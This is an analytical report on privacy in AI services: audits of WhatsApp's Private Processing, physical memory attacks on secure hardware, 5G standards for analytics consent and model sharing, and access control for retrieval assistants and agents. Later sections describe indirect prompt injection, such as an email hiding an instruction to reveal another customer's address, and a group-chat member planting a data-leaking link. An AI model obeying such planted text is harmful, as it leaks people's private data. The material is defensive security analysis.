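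Meta fixed all four of these flaws before the launch. Trail of Bits' article states that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, which seems inconsistent with the two high-severity issues that Meta had only partly fixed. In their summary, Hess and colleagues describe five of the eight as resolved. Based on the full list in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the two partial fixes must be among the other three: the phone could not tell Meta's machines from other genuine AMD machines, outsiders could not rebuild the server software to compare it with the published version, and the system did not check the Nvidia chips' own attestation. Meta's 2026 description includes a log of authorised machines and a check of the Nvidia chips, which would address at least two of these three flaws.

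The same comparison shows that Meta did not disguise the length of the model's output. An observer may learn a little from that length, as the traffic experiments on chatbots showed.

### What a commissioned audit can establish

Meta chose and paid both firms, which gave them a reason to avoid offending it, but the published reports contain enough embarrassing detail to suggest that they did not soften their findings much. The work also gave them access to private source code and Meta's staff, which an independent researcher would not have had. Both firms confirmed important parts of the design, including that the servers did not keep users' messages after processing.

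The reviews' limits matter more than who paid for them. Hess and colleagues did not attempt physical attacks, and neither firm examined Fastly's or Cloudflare's systems or AMD's and Nvidia's internal software. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code was still changing and that the launched version might differ. They add that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta but no obligations to WhatsApp's users, so mainly the risk of reputational damage if it came out deters them from helping Meta spy on someone.

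The firms also found some different problems. NCC Group reported that a member of a group chat might plant instructions that made the model display a web link in another member's summary, which could disclose parts of the conversation. Trail of Bits listed no corresponding problem. Different assignments and earlier fixes may explain some of the difference, but when two skilled teams find different flaws, there are probably others that both missed.

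The audits' main limitation is that they describe a 2025 service that summarised text. Meta's 2026 document also covers calls, media, keys for live audio, direct connections and web search. Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews as the system developed. Without such reviews, users should not treat the 2025 audits as evidence about the newer features.

Users can check part of the process themselves by having WhatsApp record what their phone sends to Private Processing, along with the reply and the attestation, and exporting the record as a report. The feature is off by default, and few people could interpret a chip certificate. But if a few thousand researchers and journalists used the feature, Meta could not send even a small share of users to unapproved software without a considerable risk of exposure.

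### Attacks with a hand on the machine

A processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, which are separate parts on the same circuit board. To keep encryption fast, AMD and Intel use methods that always turn the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. Someone who taps the connection between the processor and memory can see when a value returns to the same address, and someone who can also interfere with the connection can replace new ciphertext with old.

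In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks of this kind: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device inserted between the memory and the rest of the computer. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and those for TEE.fail, which worked on the newer DDR5 memory, cost less than $1,000. Together, the attacks defeated protections on AMD and Intel processors. In two of them, the researchers extracted the keys that Intel machines use for attestation. An attacker with these keys could forge attestation reports to make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The TEE.fail team showed that such forged reports could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips.

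AMD and Intel replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks with this kind of physical access. Their earlier documentation is consistent with that reply, and Hess and colleagues had already warned Meta that AMD's technology does not protect against memory tampering. The exclusion may be acceptable for a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company, because guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines.

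The hardware's makers exclude physical attacks from the threats it is designed to resist. That exclusion is especially hard to accept for WhatsApp, which promises that even Meta cannot read users' messages. Meta owns the buildings, employs the guards and can open any server. If a government secretly ordered Meta to obtain someone's messages, or a few employees with the right access decided to do so, the hardware would have to withstand physical attacks.

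The log of authorised machines helps against outsiders. A criminal could buy an AMD server, take it apart and extract its secrets, but phones should reject a machine that is not on Meta's list. NCC Group considered hardware attacks infeasible provided the system checks each machine's identity. However, it reached that view before the autumn papers appeared, and the check does not prevent attacks on machines that Meta legitimately owns. Hess and colleagues recommended seals that reveal tampering, records of who has handled each processor and, in the longer term, a way for outsiders to verify these protections.

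Meta responds only partly to this research in its October 2026 revision. It lists memory encryption as a defence against anyone who inspects the memory, although all three attacks worked on encrypted memory. Meta also concedes that data passes unencrypted between Nvidia chips when a model needs several of them, but argues that the connection is very fast and that nobody sells equipment to tap it. That argument is less reassuring given that the researchers behind the memory attacks built their own equipment cheaply. Meta says it is evaluating newer Nvidia chips, which can encrypt this connection.

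Researchers have so far demonstrated these attacks only in the laboratory, on machines they controlled. The attacks would be impractical for spying on millions of people, because the attacker has to tamper with servers one by one and cannot easily choose whose messages each server receives. Journalists' sources and dissidents have more reason to worry than people who want a summary of a parents' group chat.

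### On the phone, or in Apple's or Google's cloud

A model that runs on the phone needs no relay, data centre or attestation. The user still has to trust the phone, its operating system and the messaging app, but anyone who uses encrypted messages already trusts these. The main drawback is that a model small enough to run on a phone is less capable. Apple's general model for its phones had only about three billion parameters in the version that Knodel and colleagues describe. Green points out that many people own cheap phones with far less computing power than flagship phones, so a rule that allowed only local processing would give the best features to people who can afford expensive phones.

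Apple combines both approaches. Its software handles simpler requests on the phone and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers with Apple's own chips. According to Green, these servers run only approved software, keep no long-term data and use attestation to prove which software they are running. Each request goes to a different, randomly chosen server. Apple publishes the software for inspection, though not all of the source code. Requests can also go to ChatGPT, outside this protection, but by default the phone asks the user for permission each time.

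Knodel and colleagues object that Apple did not explain how its software chooses between processing a request on the phone and in the cloud, or whether users would know which had handled it. They also criticise Apple for turning the AI features on by default in early 2025, after launching them as opt-in.

Google announced its counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that it runs on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. The essay gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch similar systems by mid-2027.

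| Where the model runs | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| On the phone | The makers of the phone, its operating system and the messaging app |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | All of these, plus AMD and Nvidia for the chips, Meta for guarding them, and Fastly and Cloudflare not to help Meta cheat |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple, for the phone, the server chips, the software and the data centres, plus the messaging app |
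| Google's Private AI Compute | Google, for the AI chips, the software and the data centres, plus the makers of the phone and the messaging app |

Meta's arrangement divides trust among more companies, so some kinds of abuse would require several of them to cooperate, but it also has more parts that can fail. An iPhone owner who uses Apple's cloud doesn't have to trust another company, since Apple could already read everything on the phone by shipping a malicious update. However, such an update would leave traces on devices that researchers can buy and examine, whereas they cannot enter the building that houses a tampered server. This is a good reason to prefer processing data on the phone whenever the phone can do the job.

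Green calls Apple's design a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption, but much better than an ordinary AI service whose employees can presumably access the data. Both judgements also apply to Meta's system. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* is more critical. It calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and considers a local model the minimum for private AI in a chat.

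Running the model locally would not resolve Green's larger worry that, once a capable assistant can read everything on a phone, a government could require it to answer questions about the owner, such as whether they have cheated on their taxes. Only the answer would have to leave the phone, not the messages. Attestation can prove which software is running, but people still have to decide whose questions the software may answer.

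## Access control for models inside networks

A model's operator must decide who may query it and what data it may use to answer. Access control is the set of rules and checks that enforce those decisions. Phone companies have long used it, for example, to keep shop staff out of the call records that a fraud team needs. Large models make access control harder because they can retain data from training, combine facts from many records and act on what they read.

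Suppose a phone company gives its customer-service staff an assistant. The company has to limit which records the assistant can read for each employee and what actions it can take, since an assistant that can order a replacement SIM card could hand a customer's number to a thief. If the company fine-tuned the model on customers' calls, it also has to guard the file of trained parameters. Carlini and colleagues needed about 100,000 queries to find a nine-digit canary. A company could notice and block that many queries to its own service, but it cannot see the queries a thief runs on a stolen copy.

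### Why a file's permissions do not bind a trained model

A computer checks a file's permissions each time somebody opens it. Training a model on the file changes the model's parameters, and afterwards the model can answer questions about it without opening it again. If the company later deletes the file or revokes somebody's access, the parameters don't change.

An assistant's answer $y$ depends on the question $q$, the parameters $\theta$ and the records $R_{u,t}$ that the system retrieves for user $u$ at time $t$:

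$$y = M_{\theta}(q, R_{u,t})$$

A permission check controls only $R_{u,t}$. The parameters are the same for everyone, so if the training data included a memo that only the personnel department could read, the whole company uses a model trained on that memo. The memo may have left no recoverable trace in the parameters, but if it left one, no permission check will stop the model from repeating what it retained.

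One strict option is to let people query the model only if they may read everything in its training data. That works for a small team but not for a whole company. Unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, is too unreliable to enforce permissions that change every week. It is more practical to keep restricted records out of training and retrieve them when someone with permission asks a question. If an employee moves from personnel to sales on Monday, the system can stop retrieving personnel records for her that day.

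A company that uses retrieval may still want to fine-tune a model on its products and writing style, but it can do so using only material that all the model's users are allowed to see.

### One analytics request in a 5G network

3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations behind 4G and 5G, has written detailed public rules for models inside mobile networks. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) describes how separate 3GPP groups work on radio access, on services and architecture, and on core network protocols and devices. It reports that AI entered the 5G Advanced architecture in Release 18 of the standards. The security rules are in TS 33.501, which 3GPP (2026) updated in January. They apply to models that analyse the network, for instance by predicting congestion, rather than to chatbots, but they address the same problems.

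Suppose an operator wants to predict how phones move through a district on match days. In 5G, the network data analytics function (NWDAF) does such work. One part of it trains models and another uses them, and the two can come from different vendors. A request could proceed as follows:

1. The training function obtains a list of the subscribers whose phones are in the district.
2. It looks up each subscriber's consent in the subscriber database and leaves out those who have not agreed to model training.
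3. It gets an access token, a digital pass, from the network's registry. It sends this to a data collector, together with signed proof of its own identity.
4. The collector checks the token, finds out which part of the network holds the data and asks the registry for another token. The registry checks that both the collector and the training function may have the data, and names both in the new token.
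5. The data source compares the token with the training function's proof of identity. If they match, it releases the data, normally over an encrypted connection.
6. The training function trains the model and can place it in a repository, with a list of the functions that may fetch it.
7. An analysis function from another vendor asks the registry for permission to get the model. The registry checks whether the training function accepts that vendor for this kind of analysis.
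8. The training function checks the resulting token and adds the analysis function to the repository's list. The analysis function gets one more token, for the repository, then fetches the model and decrypts it.

Naming both the collector and the training function in the token is a sensible precaution. A collector needs wide access because it serves many functions. If data sources checked only the collector, a function could obtain data it had no right to by requesting it through the collector. This weakness can remain in networks with older equipment, because a registry from Release 16 or earlier checks only the collector. The current rules then require the collector to check the training function, so the network relies on one safeguard instead of several.

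### Consent and its withdrawal

The consent record shows whether the subscriber agreed and for what purpose, so a subscriber can allow analytics but refuse model training. A function that enforces consent must reject any request whose purpose it cannot establish. Consent lasts until the subscriber withdraws it.

The consent check has limits even when it works. The training function first has to identify who is in the district so that it can check their consent, and that information is itself location data. The operator already has this data to run the network, but the training function receives it before any consent is checked. Consent is also tied to the subscription, so the person who signed a family contract may consent for everyone on it, and 3GPP leaves open how the others authorise that. For data from an app on the phone, 3GPP's *6.2.9 User consent for analytics* makes the app's provider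 responsible for obtaining consent.

If another network function requests analytics about one person who has not consented, the network can refuse and send an error. If the request covers a group, the network leaves out those who have not consented and sends no error, according to 3GPP's *7 Nnwdaf Services Description*. This avoids revealing that somebody refused, but it can distort the results. For example, if older customers refuse more often, a model of movement in a district will represent younger people better, and its users may not know.

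When a subscriber withdraws consent, the database notifies the functions that requested updates, which must then stop collecting and processing that person's data. They may delete the data they already have, quarantine it or keep it temporarily, depending on the law and the operator's policy. The training function stops using the data for training. If a model concerns only that person, the function also stops supplying it to others. If a model covers a group, the function excludes that person from then on.

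The consent clauses contain no procedure for removing the person's influence from a group model the operator has already trained, or for recalling copies. Ericsson, in an article on consent in 3GPP standards, distinguishes between a duty to "stop utilizing" data and a duty to "stop holding" it. Under European law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the company needs another legal basis to continue. If the trained model counts as personal data under the European regulators' test, keeping it may also require such a basis. To honour a withdrawal fully, an operator would have to retrain the model without the person's data and replace every copy.

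3GPP treats training and use separately for positioning too. Where consent rules apply, an operator needs a user's consent to train a positioning model on their data. The operator only has to respect the user's location privacy settings when it uses the trained model to locate their phone.

### Sharing the trained model

The checks on model sharing determine which vendors and network functions may receive a model. They do not test whether the model has memorised anything. An approved vendor with valid access tokens could therefore receive a model that reveals subscribers' movements.

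3GPP describes stored models as encrypted unless the training function and the repository belong to the same system, vendor and security domain. Each vendor chooses its own encryption method, and the specification does not cover how companies exchange keys. Once an analysis function has decrypted a model, removing that function from the repository's list does not erase its copy.

Several analytics functions can also train a model together through federated learning. The registry then checks whether the function leading the training comes from a vendor that the others accept. This keeps out unauthorised participants, but an authorised one can still analyse the updates it receives. The annex on analytics requires neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy, so operators that want these protections have to add them.

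When a subscriber travels abroad, the home and foreign networks may exchange analytics. The supplying network must check which kinds of analysis the other may receive and decide whether to anonymise or restrict the results. 3GPP leaves the method to the implementation, so two operators could follow the same rule and provide very different protection. This difference matters because researchers have easily re-identified people from location traces.

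### What operators have to do

3GPP's drafting conventions, printed in its *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026), reserve "shall" for mandatory requirements and "may" for permission. A plain statement that something "is" the case does not count as a requirement. 3GPP mostly uses such statements for model sharing, writing that the registry "verifies" a vendor or that the model "is stored" in encrypted form. The annex is normative, so a vendor would probably treat these steps as binding, but the wording is weaker than it is for data collection.

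| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Check consent before processing | Mandatory where regulation or the operator's policy requires consent |
| Stop collecting and processing after withdrawal | Mandatory under the same condition |
| Delete data collected before withdrawal | Optional, unless the law requires it |
| Check tokens before releasing data through the collector | Mandatory |
| Name the kind of analysis in a federated learning token | Optional |
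| Check the vendor and encrypt the model when sharing it | Part of the procedure, mostly without "shall" |
| Remove one person's influence from a trained group model | No procedure in the consent clauses |
| Get consent to collect data on phones for training models in the network | Disputed in February 2026 |
| Control AI agents in the 6G core | Under study |

Under the condition in the first row, an operator can follow the standard without asking anyone for consent if neither national law nor its own policy requires it.

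The dispute about data from phones began when 3GPP's radio experts asked its security group whether the network needs a user's consent to collect data on the phone and train its own models with it. 3GPP (2025) recorded in its November agenda that the chair asked for a show of hands and the group postponed the question. In February, 3GPP (2026) recorded no consensus among the companies. The operator Orange objected even to sending a letter that reported the disagreement.

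Work on 6G was at an even earlier stage. The February draft of the security study listed seven areas, none of them about AI, and the privacy aspects of the architecture were still undecided. Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and eleven other organisations proposed adding an area on AI security in 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), but left the list of problems to solve blank.

Meanwhile, the architects had moved on to AI agents. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* describes a May 2026 proposal for agents that receive a goal from a user or an app and call existing network functions as tools. It identifies two competing approaches, while slides from the operators' association GSMA (2026) list three positions on where to place AI in the core.

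Under the 5G rules, a network function requests a particular service for a known purpose. An agent that chooses its own tools may need access that nobody can specify in advance, so an operator may be tempted to give it all the access it could need. The 6G rules will have to prevent such broad access if token checks are to remain useful.

### Assistants that read email and customer records

Companies already face this access control problem with assistants that search emails, documents and customer files. In permission-aware retrieval, the system identifies the user from the login, searches only the records this user may open, and adds the best matches to the prompt. Ordinary software filters the records before the model receives any, so a user cannot persuade the model to reveal a record it was not given.

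A common shortcut is to let the assistant search everything through one powerful account and instruct the model to withhold what the user may not see, which makes the protection depend on the model's behaviour. If the search index keeps its own copy of the permissions and updates it only at night, an employee who loses access in the morning can still query the records all day. The permission check can also fail, as it did in Microsoft's Copilot. Many people have permission to open old shared folders that they would never find on their own. An assistant can find them in seconds, so a company should clean up its permissions before it introduces one.

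Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task requires. An assistant answering a question about a bill needs that customer's recent invoices, but not their call records or the ability to change their address. The company can grant access for this one request and withdraw it afterwards.

To build *InferPriv*, a test of assistants with saved memories, Huang and colleagues had to decide in advance which memories each task needed. Three language models went through 300 invented memories and found an explicit constraint, such as a diet or an appointment, in only 66. The models then judged whether each constraint mattered for each of ten tasks. All three agreed on 94.5% of the 660 combinations, and the researchers checked the other 36 by hand. This suggests that software could filter out most memories before an assistant starts work. However, agreement between models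 does not prove that they are right, and real memories are messier than invented ones.

Each user's memory also needs its own storage area, which the system selects by login rather than by a name in the conversation. The ixi-O leak showed what can happen when a server mixes up customers' data. Separate storage areas do not help when information from one part of a user's life should be kept from people in another. Huang and colleagues cite PrivacyLens, a benchmark with a case in which an assistant reveals a job-search meeting to the user's manager. Ordinary permissions allow this because the assistant may both read the user's calendar and write to the manager. The system also needs a rule about which information may go to which recipient, much as contextual integrity would suggest.

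Search systems often convert documents into lists of numbers and keep them in a vector store, which finds passages with similar meanings. A company should protect these numbers like the documents themselves, since they may reveal the text, as the numbers in split inference did. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, but not from an assistant that has permission to search the store, because the system decrypts the data for it.

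Logs can also expose sensitive data. An investigator needs to know who asked, which records the system retrieved and what the assistant did. The log can often contain record numbers and permission decisions instead of the full text, so a stolen log would reveal much less. The company needs the full prompts and answers to trace memorised data, but it might store them separately for a short time and let only a few people read them.

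### The Ericsson survey and tests of leakage

Bose and Adyapak recommend many of these controls for telecom companies in their November 2026 survey. They would apply least privilege to models, vector stores and the memory of AI agents, encrypt the stores, divide cloud systems into separate segments, and change passwords and keys often. They also recommend that a separate layer check each action before an agent uses a tool, and that operators record which agent caused which action and watch for unusual behaviour.

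The last two recommendations matter because network agents can assign each other tasks. An attacker who controls an agent that summarises faults may be able to use it to request sensitive logs from another agent. Bose and Adyapak warn that "access to agent memory is effectively access to the network". *Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also warns that cooperating agents may accidentally leak confidential data to one another.

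This is sound security advice, but the survey does not measure how well any of the controls work. It therefore doesn't show operators how much leakage an action check would prevent, how many legitimate actions the check would block, or whether to add encryption before improving logging. Bose and Adyapak acknowledge that the trade-offs between performance, cost and security are poorly understood.

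Huang and colleagues describe two tests that could help operators detect leaks of personal data. AgentDAM gives an agent a document and a task on the web, then checks whether the agent includes personal facts the task does not require. AgentLeak examines the messages agents send each other and the memory they share. An operator would need both kinds of test, because an agent can write a harmless reply to a customer after passing the customer's whole file to another agent.

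In *InferPriv*'s test of GPT-6.1 Sol, an instruction to protect privacy lowered the rate at which recipients could guess the sensitive attribute only from 40.8% to 25.2%. An access limit that withheld the records would have lowered it to zero.

Across the five assistants, the instruction reduced the share of replies that met all the user's stated needs by only 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. Withholding the sensitive records should also have had little effect on this share, since hardly any of the tasks required them. But this measure doesn't cover needs that the user never stated. For example, a traveller with diabetes might be glad if the assistant requested a refrigerator, but an assistant without access to the health records would have no reason to do so. In such cases, the user could be asked to release a record for one booking.

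### Hostile instructions inside messages

An attacker can make an assistant misuse permissions that were set correctly. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved messages as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark each part and train the model to follow instructions only from the developer and the user. But this behaviour is learned, and a retrieved message written to look like an instruction can sometimes override it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks, which they called indirect prompt injection, on real applications in 2023.

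A stranger could email a phone company to complain about a bill and hide in the message an instruction for the company's AI assistant to include another customer's address in its reply. The assistant is allowed to read addresses because it arranges deliveries, and to send emails because it answers complaints. Both permission checks therefore succeed, and the stranger gets the address without breaking into any account. In an experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, an inserted instruction extracted a social security number from an AI personal assistant, which shows that current models can be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

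Filters that look for hostile text help, but attackers can keep trying. If a filter caught 99% of hostile messages and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 would get through is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

Limiting the assistant's access is more dependable. If the system lets the assistant open only the file of the customer who sent the message, a request for another customer's address fails even when the model attempts the lookup. The company has to verify the sender first, since anyone can type a false name into an email. Similarly, 5G requires a data source to check both the function that makes a request and the collector that delivers it.

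A personal email assistant is harder to protect, because its owner is allowed to read the entire mailbox and write to anyone. To steal data, an attacker needs the assistant to read hostile text, have access to private data and be able to send something out. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. The assistant could, for example, summarise incoming mail but need the owner's approval to send anything. The restriction has to cover web links and images as well as emails, because opening a link can transmit data inside its address. Approval works only if the owner reads what the assistant is about to send, and someone who approves fifty routine replies a day may stop reading them.
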